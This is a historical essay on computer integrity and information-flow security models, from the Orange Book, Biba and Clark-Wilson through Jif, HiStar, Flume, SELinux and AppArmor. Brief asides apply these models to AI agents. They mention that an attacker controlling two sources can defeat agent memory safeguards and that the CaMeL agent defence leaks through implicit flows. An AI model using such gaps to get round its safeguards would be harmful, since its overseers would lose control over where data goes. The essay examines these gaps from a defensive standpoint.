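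Honeywell shipped every copy of Multics with the secrecy labels it had added for the Air Force, but it set all users and all data to the lowest level. The labels therefore gave no protection unless customers assigned levels themselves.

### Weak demand and slow evaluation

Many participants blame the customer. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees said that government requests for bids implied strong security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened. Evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, so buyers chose cheaper and newer ones. Low sales then raised the price of each secure system further. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) likewise cites high development costs and a small user community as the reasons multilevel security stayed out of commercial products.

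Schaefer's recollections suggest that demand was also misdirected. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system on the grounds that the requirement would be anticompetitive, since only Multics qualified. Other buyers demanded A1 for closed sites where B1 would have been enough because nearly everyone was cleared for nearly everything. One asked for A2, which did not exist. New users found the secrecy rules confusing and frustrating. Schaefer and his colleagues could not get the Center's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the Center's own list.

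Manufacturers also had good reason to complain about the evaluations. The criteria were ambiguous, and the Center treated each ruling on their meaning as a precedent. Schaefer recalls that a ruling could take weeks, months or years, while the manufacturer waited to learn whether its design was acceptable. The rulings also tended to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". Boebert explains in Van Vleck's history that this was hard to stop because attacks kept improving. A company evaluated in 1983 had to meet a tougher interpretation than one evaluated in 1981, and spend more to do it. The Center could freeze the old interpretation and approve outdated security, or make the earlier company pay again.

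The evaluators disagreed. Olin Sibert, who worked on the Multics evaluation, thought senior staff remembered a better system than the one being evaluated. If the criteria were intended to mean something else, he says, they should have been written differently. IBM's RACF, a mainframe add-on, supports his view. The C2 class was modeled on RACF, but RACF received only C1 because IBM let customers turn off auditing to gain speed.

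Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, calls the process time-consuming and costly for manufacturers. He finds it hard to see the effort as anything but a failure if it was meant to produce a rich supply of high-assurance systems with mandatory controls, but he sees a stronger case for success if the aim was to get manufacturers to put security controls in their products. Schaefer still defends the seven fixed classes and blames the wording, the shortage of experienced developers and evaluators, and excessive caution.

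Cheaper hardware also reduced the need for one computer to handle several secrecy levels. Schaefer quotes the Anderson panel's prediction that computers would become cheap enough to give each user one, although the panel expected people to keep sharing data. Military bases ended up with separate ordinary computers for each secrecy level. A switch lets one person use several of them from the same desk, and one-way links carry data from lower levels to higher ones.

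These explanations fit the expensive, highly rated systems well, but Biba's rules less well. FreeBSD's Biba module is free, needs no government rating and runs on ordinary hardware, yet it is still optional.

### Problems with the rules themselves

Every multilevel system needed programs that could break its rules. An analyst who edits a top secret report down to a secret version needs software that may write to a lower level. A scheduler, which decides which program runs next, serves all levels at once, so other programs can use it to signal between levels. Schaefer recalls that designers could not verify such programs against the flow rules, even when the programs did exactly what their specifications required. This was one reason researchers stopped calling their systems "secure" and began calling them "trusted".

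The exempt software could be as large as the part that enforced the rules. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and another 10,000 in trusted programs outside it. FreeBSD's module has a label, "biba/equal", that exempts a program or file from the rules. Exemptions made the proofs less valuable to buyers, but they probably did not determine whether the systems were adopted, since any usable system needs some.

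Choosing levels was harder for integrity than for secrecy. The military already had clearances for people and classifications for documents, and a Defense Department guide called the Yellow Book related them to evaluation classes. Irvine and Levin, in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems*, note that no such guide existed for integrity. Researchers had proposed basing a program's integrity level on its evaluation, but in practice designers had to rely on their judgement. Most commercial software had no evaluation that would justify a high level.

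That leads to Irvine and Levin's main objection. They looked at systems that put commercial applications on top of a carefully built security kernel, so that users could keep familiar software. For secrecy this can work. If a word processor is faulty or malicious, the kernel can still prevent it from sending secret data to a lower level. But the kernel cannot tell whether the word processor has saved the number that the user typed. The error may also occur entirely within one integrity level, where Biba's rules have nothing to check. Irvine and Levin therefore require:

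integrity of the software component ≥ integrity of the running subject ≥ integrity of the data it modifies

An air force that keeps its targeting data in a highly trusted database and edits it with an office package can trust the edited data only as far as it trusts the office package. To get high-integrity data, it also has to replace the office package with a trustworthy one. Faster evaluation or firmer procurement rules would have changed this only if they had also produced trustworthy versions of the applications people wanted. This software problem was more severe than the one capability machines faced, because those machines could at least run an old program under emulation, whereas under Biba's model running the program lowers the integrity of the data it edits.

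### Where integrity levels did spread

Multilevel integrity did better in industrial equipment, often without Biba's name or an Orange Book rating. In an electricity company, the safety systems run independently at the highest integrity level, and the power dispatch systems can read their state but cannot influence them. A railway's passenger displays can take information from the signalling system but should have no way to affect it. A heart monitor can let ordinary users read its calibration data but allow only a technician to change it.

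These systems avoid most of the problems that Biba's rules had on general-purpose computers. A railway signal, for example, doesn't need to run general-purpose software such as an office package. Engineers know in advance what each component does and which other components it needs input from. They can set its integrity level based on the consequences of its failure, which seldom change.

Even here the rules need exceptions. A car's airbag system sits on a less critical network than its engine, but it has to switch off the engine when an airbag deploys, in case of a fuel fire. Builders also get the separation wrong. In 2010, security researchers found that the barrier between a car's cabin electronics and the network controlling its engine and brakes was completely inadequate.

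## Clark and Wilson's rules for commercial data, from 1987

Railway engineers can decide in advance that a passenger display must never affect a signal, but a company can't protect its accounts that way because they consist largely of figures that staff type in from suppliers' invoices and customers' orders. Biba's strict rules would stop a trusted accounting program from reading these figures. In April 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed different rules, based on what businesses already did to prevent fraud and error.

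That October, 38 researchers, system designers, consultants and company security managers met to examine the proposal. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the group's findings, the original paper and a reply from Clark and Wilson.

### Why military labels did not suit business

Clark and Wilson argued that most work on computer security dealt with disclosure, which was the military's main concern. A company worries more about whether its records are correct. An invoice clerk who steals is usually authorized to see the payments file and to make some changes to it. The company therefore needs to control which changes the clerk can make and who else has to approve them.

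Labels can do part of this. In 1982 Lipner designed a scheme for commercial systems, described by Jaeger, that uses separate categories for production and development to keep programmers away from live data. But a label only relates a user to a file. Clark and Wilson wanted to relate a user, a program and the data, so that a clerk could change the payments file only by running one particular program. They also wanted to split sensitive tasks between people, which accountants call separation of duties.

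### The nine rules

The model protects constrained data items, such as a ledger. All other data, including whatever a user types, are unconstrained data items. A transformation procedure is a program allowed to change constrained data. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained data are valid, much as an accountant does when balancing the books.

The computer enforces four of the rules:

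- E1: Only a transformation procedure certified for a constrained item may change that item.
- E2: A user may run a procedure only on the data listed for that user and that procedure.
- E3: The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure.
- E4: Only the person who certifies a procedure may change the lists that concern it, and that person may not run it.

A person has to certify the other five:

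- C1: The verification procedures correctly establish that the constrained data are valid.
- C2: Each transformation procedure, if it starts with valid data, leaves valid data.
- C3: The lists of who may run what keep conflicting duties apart.
- C4: Each procedure adds enough to a permanent log for someone to reconstruct what it did.
- C5: Each procedure that accepts unconstrained data either turns it into valid constrained data or rejects it, whatever the input.

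Rule C5 is a form of endorsement. Biba's model needs a separate trusted program to check the data, whereas Clark and Wilson let the program that uses the data check it.

### Paying a $1,500 invoice

Suppose Dana enters invoices for a small firm and Omar approves payments. A supplier delivers paper worth $1,500. Dana runs the "enter invoice" procedure, which adds $1,500 to the firm's inventory and $1,500 to its debts. Omar then runs "approve payment", which subtracts $1,500 from both cash and debts.

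| | Cash | Stock | Owed to suppliers | Owners' share | Cash + stock = owed + owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $20,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $26,000 | $30,000 = $30,000 |
| After Dana's entry | $20,000 | $11,500 | $5,500 | $26,000 | $31,500 = $31,500 |
| After Omar's approval | $18,500 | $11,500 | $4,000 | $26,000 | $30,000 = $30,000 |

The books balance at every stage. Different rules block different frauds:

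| Attempted fraud | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Dana opens the ledger in a text editor and changes a balance | E1 |
| Dana tries to approve the invoice she entered | E2, if the lists satisfy C3 |
| Dana tries to log in as Omar without his password | E3 |
| Dana tries to give herself permission to approve payments | E4 |
| Dana enters an invoice from a supplier that does not exist | C5 |
| A programmer makes the payment procedure send $1,600 for a $1,500 debt | C2; if the certifier misses it, the check under C1 finds the books $100 out |
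| Omar approves a bad payment and denies it | none, but the log under C4 identifies him |

The C rules protect the firm only if the certifier did the work properly. Even then, Dana and Omar could agree to pay a real supplier for paper that never arrived. The figures would match those in the first table, so a procedure that only balanced the books would miss the fraud. To detect it, someone would have to count the stock and find $10,000 worth instead of the $11,500 recorded in the books. Larger companies make this fraud harder by having different people order the goods, receive them and authorise payment.

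### Who certifies the programs

Clark and Wilson intended the rules to support a proof by induction. If the data start valid and every transformation procedure preserves validity, the data remain valid however many procedures run. The proof depends on C2, so a person has to establish that each procedure is correct, and do so again whenever a programmer changes it.

The model gives no method for checking that a program is correct. Clark and Wilson explained after the workshop that they had meant to allow any technique acceptable in the circumstances. A colleague might read the code, or a specialist might prove it correct. At the rate estimated for DEC's VAX kernel, which would have taken decades to verify, one specialist would need 167 to 500 working days to prove a 1,000-line payment program correct. A change in tax law could then require repeating much of that work.

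Boebert, the critic of capability systems, led the workshop's group on assurance. The group listed several existing and planned systems that could enforce the E rules, and declared their enforcement "a solved problem". It had serious doubts about the C rules. If "valid" means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts in any way that keeps them balanced. The group doubted that anyone could find a stricter definition under which correct individual procedures would guarantee correct accounts overall.

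The group also questioned how much the verification procedures would add. Programmers would probably write them to mirror the specification for the transformation procedures. Since most errors in specifications are omissions, both procedures could miss the same case.

Clark and Wilson accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that, in practice, a company needs verification procedures because it does not fully trust the other rules. They added that these procedures should check the data against the outside world as well as for internal consistency. This is sensible accounting, and it would catch Dana and Omar, but the firm then relies on a periodic stock count for assurance that the proof was supposed to give continuously.

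### Attempts on labelled and capability systems

Designers found the enforcement rules fairly easy to implement. Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems, a security company, set out eight administrative steps for applying the model to a system with integrity labels. The administrator creates a category for each job, such as invoice clerk, and another for each kind of protected data, such as accounts payable. Nobody gets permission to write protected data directly. Instead, the administrator gives the invoice program two labels, one that lets it read what invoice clerks type and one that lets it write to accounts payable. Under Biba's original rules, a program has only one label, so it could not do both. Lee's method still requires someone to certify the program before the administrator assigns the labels.

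Boebert showed how to enforce the rules on LOCK, a computer that Honeywell was developing with special security hardware. His group identified two capability designs that could also enforce them, one by Paul Karger of DEC and one for SMITE, a machine from Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment. Capabilities suit rule E1 because a transformation procedure can hold the only capability to change the ledger. IBM's System/38, which was already on sale, recorded who had written each program and kept that record when the program went into use, but it did not use the record to stop authors from running their own programs.

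These projects did not reduce the work of certification. LOCK's developers had found that even very simple applications produced large numbers of transformation procedures and constrained items. At the end of the workshop, participants complained that nobody had produced a significant example showing that such a model was viable.

### An older system at IBM

William Murray, Wilson's colleague at Ernst & Whinney, thought such an example already existed. In a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint, he argues that IBM's Advanced Administrative System met all nine rules. IBM had begun it in 1966, mainly for its sales branches, and by the late 1980s it had tens of thousands of users and processed hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. Users could run only named transactions, and programmers worked on a separate system with test data.

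IBM added separation of duties later. An early audit found many users with combinations of permissions that broke good practice, and the developers replied that this was a problem for the users' managers. As the number of transactions grew, no manager could know all the conflicts, so IBM built a "conflict matrix" in which the owner of each transaction listed the others that the same person should not run. IBM first intended the matrix only as advice, but later audits still found too many exceptions. It then made the system refuse conflicting permissions unless a security administrator allowed them.

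Some managers got around such controls by issuing a second user ID to an employee whose job required two permissions that an application kept apart. Murray says that they did this "in all innocence", but it left the controls confused or even compromised. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that a computer cannot tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. AI agents whose memory requires two independent sources before data gains authority have a similar problem, since one attacker may control both.

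IBM's experience is good evidence that a large business can operate under the enforcement rules for decades, but much weaker evidence for certification. Before a program went into use, its developer, owner and maintainer certified that it met IBM's specification. The model permits this kind of certification, but it falls far short of proving that the program preserves valid data.

### CW-Lite drops the proof

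In *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006) tried to make the Clark-Wilson model practical on Linux. They observed that most widely used systems ran without any integrity verification of this kind, and blamed the burden of formally verifying programs. Their version, CW-Lite, doesn't require formal verification. It also requires programs to filter only the inputs that untrusted processes can affect, whereas Clark and Wilson required filtering on every input.

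Let s be a trusted process, sᵢ any other process, and I a point in the program where s takes input. CW-Lite requires that:

flow(sᵢ, s, I) and not filter(s, I) → int(sᵢ) ≥ int(s)

If data flows from sᵢ to s through an input that s does not filter, sᵢ must be at least as trusted as s.

The researchers built this on SELinux, a module that adds mandatory access control to Linux, and gave each process two sets of permissions. The default set allows input only from trusted processes. The second set also allows some untrusted input, but it applies only while the program opens an input that its developer has marked with the annotation DO_FILTER. An analysis tool called Gokyo searches the system's policy for any untrusted process that could still affect the default inputs.

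They tried CW-Lite on OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, and vsftpd, a file-transfer server. OpenSSH had three interfaces that needed filtering, and vsftpd had one. Two kinds of log data also needed the annotation, although the programs do not interpret that data.

The policy took more work than the programs. Resolving 14 of 20 conflicts that Gokyo found required some understanding of what OpenSSH needed. In one case, 200 untrusted types of process could write to terminals that OpenSSH's privileged parts had permission to read. Those parts did not need the permission, so the researchers removed it. They resolved other conflicts by excluding programs such as rlogind, an older remote-login service, from the computer.

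Four interfaces is encouragingly few, but OpenSSH was a favourable case because other developers had already split it into privileged and unprivileged parts with a narrow, filtered connection between them. That connection was the only one of OpenSSH's three interfaces with substantial filtering code; the other two accepted or passed on data without examining it. A program without this structure might need extensive rewriting first.

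CW-Lite also gives a weaker guarantee, because the annotation is only the developer's promise that the program filters the input. No tool checks that the filter works, and Shankar and colleagues left proving it to future work. Jaeger lists two other models from the same period, UMIP and PPI, that also let trusted processes handle some untrusted data.

### Did businesses adopt the model?

The full model saw very little use. Jaeger notes that few applications have undergone the level of assurance it requires. Most of the implementations described at the workshop were designs for the enforcement rules, and CW-Lite was a research prototype that omitted the rule that took the most work to satisfy.

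The ideas behind the Clark-Wilson model are common, however. Database systems group changes into transactions that either complete or have no effect. Accounting software can reject entries that do not balance and require a second person to approve a payment. Auditors ask for separation of duties, and the tests Murray described as standard in 1987 are still recognisable: the person who adds a supplier should not approve its invoices, and the cashier should not keep the ledger. Companies write these policies for themselves, which is the fourth and highest degree of adoption.

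Not all of this came from the model. Double-entry bookkeeping is centuries old, and IBM's system preceded the paper by two decades. Boebert's group called the paper a first step towards codifying practices that people had followed informally for years. The common versions also leave out important rules. A database transaction can complete without error and still record a false invoice, and a database administrator who can edit the tables directly is not constrained by rule E1. Businesses adopted separation of duties and well-formed transactions, but not the certified system that Clark and Wilson built from them.

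The parts of Clark and Wilson's model in common use had two advantages over Biba's levels. Auditors kept asking for them, whether or not the computer's buyer cared about security models. Managers could also write the policy in terms of people's jobs, without judging how trustworthy a piece of software was. Certification had neither advantage, because it required that judgement and auditors could accept a sign-off instead of a proof.

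## Information-flow labels in programming languages and research systems, 1976 to 2015

Clark and Wilson left people to certify programs because no tool could determine whether a payment program was correct. A compiler can make a narrower check, on whether a program could move data somewhere the data's label doesn't allow. Dorothy Denning worked out the theory in 1976. A year later, Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* described a check simple enough to add to most existing compilers. Researchers later built programming languages and operating systems around such labels. The systems worked, but people still had to write the labels and decide on the exceptions.

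### Denning's lattice

Denning wrote A → B to mean that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and ⊕ for the join of two labels. If a program computes a value from a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, and stores it in b, the flow is secure when:

label(a₁) ⊕ label(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b)

Denning argued that the labels of any consistent system form a lattice, a partial order in which any two labels have one least restrictive label above them both and one most restrictive label below them both. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, a program can move it from A to C in two steps, so forbidding the direct move would achieve nothing. Similarly, if a system allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, a program could set b to zero and use the addition to copy a.

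The lattice also lets the compiler check flows with fewer comparisons. When many inputs flow to one place, the compiler compares only their join with that place's label. When one input flows to several places, the compiler compares the input's label only with the most restrictive label that may flow to all of them.

### Explicit and implicit flows

The statement x := b copies b into x, which is an explicit flow. A program can also reveal b without copying it. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, give a four-line example, in which b is secret and x is public:

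```
x := 0
if b then
    x := 1
end
```

Afterwards x is 1 if b was true and 0 if it was false. This is an implicit flow, because the choice of branch reveals b. A run-time monitor could stop the program at x := 1, but the program reaches that line only when b is true, so anyone who sees whether the monitor stopped it still learns b.

Raising labels as the program runs does not solve the problem either. Denning shows this with a short program by J. S. Fenton, in which the variable a is secret while b and c start out public. The monitor raises a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

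| Statement | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| Set b and c to false | both public | both public |
| If a is false, set c to true | skipped; c stays false and public | c becomes true and secret |
| If c is false, set b to true | b becomes true, still public | skipped; b stays false and public |

In both cases b ends up equal to a, with a public label. The monitor fails because it cannot raise the label of a variable in an assignment that never runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands found the same leak in CaMeL, a defence for AI agents (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026).

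A compiler can examine both branches. It gives each point in the program a label covering every condition that determines whether execution reaches it, and joins that label with the label of any value assigned there. In the four-line example, x := 1 takes on the label of b, and since x is public, the compiler rejects the program. Denning adds that a rejected program never runs, so a deliberate violation cannot be used to signal a secret, and that checking in advance does not slow a program down. But the programmer has to declare a label for every variable.

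### Labels with owners

Myers and Liskov designed labels for people who do not trust each other or any common authority, whereas military labels rely on a central authority to decide what to release. Each label lists one or more owners and the readers each owner permits. Under the label {Alice: Bob, Carol; Dave: Carol}, only Carol may read the data, because she is the only reader on both lists. The join of two labels keeps every owner and, for each owner, only the readers that both labels allow.

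A program may weaken an owner's part of a label only if it runs with that owner's authority. Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study in which researchers use another party's statistics package:

| Step | Label afterwards |
|---|---|
| A hospital holds a patient's record | patient: patient, hospital |
| A trusted program removes the name and passes the record on | researchers: patient, researchers |
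| The researchers let the statistics package read it | researchers: researchers, package |
| The package combines it with its own private database | researchers: researchers, package; package: package |
| The package releases its claim on the result | researchers: researchers, package |
| The researchers publish | no restrictions |

After the fourth step, only the package can read the result. It cannot publish the result on its own, because the researchers' part of the label remains. The researchers cannot read the result until the package's owners agree. Every step except the first and fourth is a declassification, in which a party removes only its own restriction.

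### A Jif method before and after

Jif adds these labels to Java. In *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (2005), Askarov and Sabelfeld show what happened to ordinary Java methods when they converted them. This one, slightly adapted, checks some data against a matrix:

```
boolean validate(byte[] data, Matrix m) {
    return m.validate(data);
}
```

In Jif it becomes:

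```
boolean validate{L}(byte{L}[]{L} data, Matrix[L]{L} m):{L}
        throws IllegalArgumentException {
    if (m == null) throw new IllegalArgumentException();
    return m.validate(data);
}
```

L, which appears six times, is a label that the programmer chooses when using the code. The array needs two labels, one for its contents and one for the array itself, including its length. The label after the method's name limits where a program may call the method, since any change the method makes could reveal that the call happened. The label after the closing bracket covers what a caller learns from whether the method finishes normally or fails.

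The extra line in the body is needed for a similar reason. Java programmers don't have to mention the error that a missing matrix would cause, but Jif requires them to deal with such errors, because an error can reveal a secret just as a branch can.

The compiler can infer the labels of local variables, so programmers have fewer labels to write. Myers and Liskov wrote out every label in an early example, a password checker, and called the result "onerous".

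### Writing real programs in Jif

Askarov and Sabelfeld used Jif to write a poker game in which two players deal cards over a network without a trusted dealer. At about 4,500 lines, it was the largest program at the time in any language with information-flow labels; earlier ones had 500 and 800 lines. Askarov, then a graduate student, wrote all the versions. The plain Java version took him about 60 hours. Converting it to Jif took another 150 hours, not counting the time to learn Jif, and making the Jif version run as two separate processes took 80 more.

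The conversion exposed possible leaks in the Java version through errors that occurred while it was handling secret data. The two researchers thought the finished code was not very different from the original. But Jif had no good debugging tools, so they had to debug the Java version instead. They also found that Jif accepted the labels written for Java's existing libraries without checking them. The labels for Java's array-copying routine were wrong, so a program could use it to copy a secret array into a public one without the compiler reporting an error.

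*From languages to systems* (Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel, 2006) described an email system written in Jif as the first real-world application in a language of this kind. *SIF* (Chong, Vikram and Myers, 2007) gives the most detailed figures, for two web applications built in a newer version of Jif. One passes messages between users, sometimes only after a reviewer approves them, and the other is a shared calendar. They share a library for managing users.

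| Program | Lines of code | Lines with labels | Annotations that weaken a label | Separate decisions to weaken labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,325 | 277 | 76 | 14 |
| Calendar | 1,779 | 443 | 73 | 17 |
| User library | 925 | 283 | 31 | 8 |
| Total | 4,029 | 1,003 | 180 | 39 |

A quarter of the lines carried labels. Annotations outnumbered decisions because programmers had to release each field of a record separately. They sometimes had to change a method's labels several times, first while writing the method and then again when calling it from new places, because each use revealed flows they had not considered. Chong and colleagues wrote another 960 lines to describe Java's existing classes to the compiler.

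Speed was a smaller problem. At its peak the Jif calendar handled 1,503 requests a second, compared with 2,010 for a similar Java program, and label and permission checks took only about 9 percent of the server's processing time. The annotation burden better explains the lack of users, because a Java programmer gets a working calendar without doing this work. Askarov and Sabelfeld quote another researcher's 2004 statement that nobody had used information-flow enforcement widely "(or even narrowly!)". Developers who want to protect AI agents with labels face similar work for every tool an agent can call.

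### Labels on whole processes

Several research groups avoided annotating variables by having the operating system label whole processes and files. The system checks labels when a process reads a file or sends a message, but does not track what happens inside the process. Programs can then be written in any language, and most of their code needs no labels.

Asbestos was a new operating system built this way. Its demonstration web server kept each user's data separate, which took about 1.5 pages of memory per user. Even if an attacker took over the code that answered one user's requests, the labels stopped that code from sending out another user's data.

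HiStar (2006) aimed to reduce the amount of code that anyone had to trust. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues) reports that the system had no equivalent of Unix's all-powerful superuser account and no fully trusted code outside its kernel. An untrusted library supplied a Unix-like environment, with performance the paper describes as acceptable. HiStar could let a virus scanner read a user's private files without trusting the scanner to keep them private.

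Both systems required people to switch operating systems, as many capability systems had. Flume, which Krohn and colleagues presented in 2007, ran on ordinary Linux. A process under Flume's control sent most of its requests to a separate monitoring program, which checked the labels and acted on the process's behalf. Flume's developers moved an existing wiki, MoinMoin, to the system by changing about 2 percent of the code. The wiki became 43 percent slower at reading pages and 34 percent slower at writing them, mostly because requests had to go through the monitor.

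Laminar, a later system, labelled both operating-system resources and objects inside Java programs. Programmers marked the regions of code that handled labelled data. Converting four applications to Laminar required changes to less than 10 percent of their code, and the converted versions ran 4 to 84 percent slower.

All four remained research systems. Flume is the most informative case because it needed neither a new operating system nor extensive rewriting. Its slowness would have put off some users, but even with a faster version, developers would still have had to work out which data needed separate labels and which parts of the program could remove them. Changing even 2 percent of the application's code correctly requires understanding where its data goes.

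### How one input restricts everything after it

Labelling whole processes makes label creep worse. Suppose a process compiles a newsletter for all staff from ten files. All are open to everyone except the sixth, which contains salaries.

| Stage | Label of the process | Can it send to all staff? |
|---|---|---|
| After reading files 1 to 5 | open | yes |
| After reading file 6 | restricted | no |
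| After reading files 7 to 10 | restricted | no |
| When it sends the newsletter | restricted | no |

The system blocks the newsletter even if no salary appears in it. It cannot track which parts of the process's memory the salaries affected, so it treats all of it as affected. Saving the newsletter as a restricted file would only pass the restriction on to every process that opens it.

The risk that a process becomes restricted grows with the number of files it reads. If one file in twenty is restricted and the process reads ten at random, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With fifty files it is 92 percent. An AI agent that reads many emails and web pages has the same problem, and researchers have measured how many tasks it can no longer complete as a result.

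Labels on variables slow the spread because the text from the other nine files keeps its own label, but they do not stop it. Askarov and Sabelfeld describe code that reads a public input, uses it to update a secret, and then reads a second public input. Jif rejects the second read because the update might have failed, so reaching the next line reveals something about the secret. The programmer has to do both reads before the update.

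Operating systems need to separate the work instead. *HiStar*, a set of University of Washington course notes, gives the example of a web server that may have to take on Alice's secrecy label to read her files, and could not then reply to Bob. Asbestos dealt with this by letting one process keep an isolated context for each user, with its own labels. That works when the data divides by user, but the newsletter needs all ten files in one place, so someone has to leave out the salary file or approve the result.

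### Who decides what to release

The poker game shows why a useful program needs declassification even when it is designed to keep secrets. A player encrypts a card with a secret key and sends it to the opponent. Encryption makes the result safe to send, but its label is as restrictive as those of the key and the card because it depends on both. Without an exception, the player could never send it. Digital signatures have the same problem.

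The program had 14 declassification points. Ten released public keys, signatures, encrypted cards and similar data. One let code at a lower secrecy level see whether drawing a card had succeeded, but not the details of any error. The last three revealed a player's secret key and shuffle after the game, so the opponent could check for cheating.

Jif verified that the code at each point had the player's authority, but it could not determine whether the encryption was strong enough or whether the game was over. Revealing the key one round early would have exposed the player's hand, so Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote a separate check that ran during the game to prevent this.

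The other programs required similar judgements, which depend on information that no label contains. The medical researchers may publish only if the study has enough patients that nobody can pick out an individual. In Myers and Liskov's password checker, the programmer decided that a yes or no answer leaks little enough to be acceptable.

Labels let a reviewer of the poker game concentrate on 14 places instead of 4,500 lines, provided the library labels are right. This is an advantage over Clark and Wilson's certification, which covered the whole program. But a person still has to get those places right, and routine exceptions can obscure the important ones. Of the 39 decisions in Chong and colleagues' programs, 26 were for access control, mostly to move data in and out of a database. Only one arose from imprecision in the compiler's analysis, so a better compiler would have removed very few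 of them.

### Perl's taint mode

Perl, a scripting language that many early websites used, includes a much narrower form of tracking called taint mode. It has two labels, tainted and untainted. Perl marks anything from outside the program, including what users type, as tainted, and the mark spreads to values computed from it. If the program tries to use a tainted value in a shell command or as the name of a file to write to, Perl stops the program.

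The programmer writes no labels, because Perl's developers decided which sources were untrusted and which operations were dangerous. The only extra work is endorsement. To use a file name that a visitor typed, for example, the program matches it against a pattern, such as letters and digits only, and Perl treats the matched part as untainted. Taint mode is optional for most scripts, but Perl turns it on automatically for scripts that run with more authority than the person who started them, because these, like Hardy's compiler, are likely confused deputies.

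Taint mode ignores most implicit flows. For example, if a script uses a tainted value to choose between two fixed strings, the chosen string is untainted. A careless programmer can also write a pattern that matches anything, and Perl will treat the result as untainted. These gaps matter less when the goal is to catch honest programmers who forget to check an input than they would if the goal were to stop someone from deliberately leaking a secret.

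Other researchers applied the same two labels to existing web applications in PHP and Java, and Chong and colleagues note that such tools found previously unknown bugs. Developers could benefit from these tools without first rewriting their applications, as Jif required. But two labels cannot express what different users may see, as Jif's labels could. In the Jif calendar, for example, Alice could let Bob see that she was busy at three o'clock without letting him see whom she was meeting.

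## Mandatory access control in ordinary operating systems, 2000 to 2026

Perl's taint mode came inside a language programmers already used. From 2000, developers tried the same approach with mandatory access control, adding it to Linux, FreeBSD, Windows and later phones. They mainly wanted to limit the damage when an attacker took over a program. Ambient authority makes that damage worse. AppArmor's *Where Do LSMs Fit* explains that a web server can read every file its account owns, including secrets unrelated to the website.

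### SELinux's types

In 2000, the US National Security Agency released SELinux, the Linux module on which Shankar and colleagues later built CW-Lite. According to Stanford's 2022 slides, the military needed secure systems, but civilian demand was too weak for manufacturers to supply them. The designers therefore separated the policy from the mechanism that enforces it, so that most customers could load a simple policy and the military could load a strict one into the same product.

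SELinux relies mainly on type enforcement, which Boebert and Dick Kain had devised as an alternative to Biba's levels. Every process and file has a label called a type, and types have no ranking. The policy lists what processes of one type may do to objects of another, and SELinux refuses everything else. One rule looks like this:

```
allow sysadm_t insmod_exec_t:file x_file_perms;
```

Here sysadm_t is the type of an administrator's processes, and insmod_exec_t is the type of the file containing insmod, a program that loads extra code into the kernel. The last part stands for the permissions needed to execute a file. The rule lets an administrator start insmod, but insmod needs five more rules to do its job:

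- The administrator's process may switch to a new type, insmod_t.
- The insmod file may serve as the way into that type.
- A process of that type may use files the administrator's process already had open.
- It may load code into the kernel.
- It may notify the administrator's process when it finishes.

A web server has a different type. If the policy has no rules allowing that type to load code into the kernel, an attacker who takes over the server cannot do so, even with the superuser's permissions.

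Types can also express policies that levels cannot. In the slides' example, a clerk records an invoice, a purchasing officer confirms that the goods arrived and a supervisor approves payment. The policy gives the invoice a different type at each stage and lets each employee move it only to the next stage, much as Clark and Wilson wanted.

The drawback is the number of rules. In *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, Langley (2005) put the configuration for a typical SELinux system at about 250,000 lines, in a language that very few people understood. The Stanford slides give a figure of 73,000 rules for Fedora, a version of Linux. This does not show that the policy shrank, because one figure counts lines and the other counts rules.

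### AppArmor's paths

AppArmor, another set of mandatory controls for Linux, identifies files by their paths. Each confined program has a profile that lists what it may use. A simplified profile for vsftpd, the file-transfer server, might contain:

```
/usr/sbin/vsftpd {
    /etc/vsftpd/**     r,
    /var/log/xferlog   w,
}
```

The server may read anything in its configuration directory and write to its transfer log. A working profile would need more lines, but an administrator can guess what each one means.

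AppArmor and SELinux behave differently when files move. If an administrator writes a web page in a home directory and then moves it to the website's directory, AppArmor applies the rules for the new location at once. Under SELinux, the page normally keeps its home-directory type, so the web server may be unable to read it even though the ordinary file permissions allow it. AppArmor's reliance on paths is also a weakness, because Unix lets one file have several names, and different rules may cover them.

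### LOMAC and the loss of open files

In *LOMAC* (2001), Fraser suggests that earlier mandatory controls had failed to spread because they were incompatible with existing software, made more work for administrators and disrupted people's habits. The LOMAC system therefore came with a built-in policy, for people who would never write one, and could be loaded into a standard Linux kernel.

LOMAC has two integrity levels. System programs and their configuration files are high, while the network and most users' files are low. A list of 25 rules assigns these levels by path. LOMAC then applies Biba's low-water mark, so a web server drops to low as soon as it receives its first request. Low processes cannot send signals to high ones.

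A few programs have to be exempt. The system log must accept messages from low processes, and remote administration would be impossible if the login service dropped to the low level whenever it read from the network. Fraser also supplied a program that copies a low file, such as a downloaded update, to the high part of the system. This is endorsement, and LOMAC relies on the administrator to check the file first.

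Compiling the Linux kernel took 3.1 percent longer with LOMAC running. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of the laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to mention it. The chief scientist, who was using the machine only lightly, did not notice for 11 days. But LOMAC was unobtrusive partly because it left users' own files unprotected. An earlier version with three levels protected some of those files, but it required users to open separate text editors for files at different levels.

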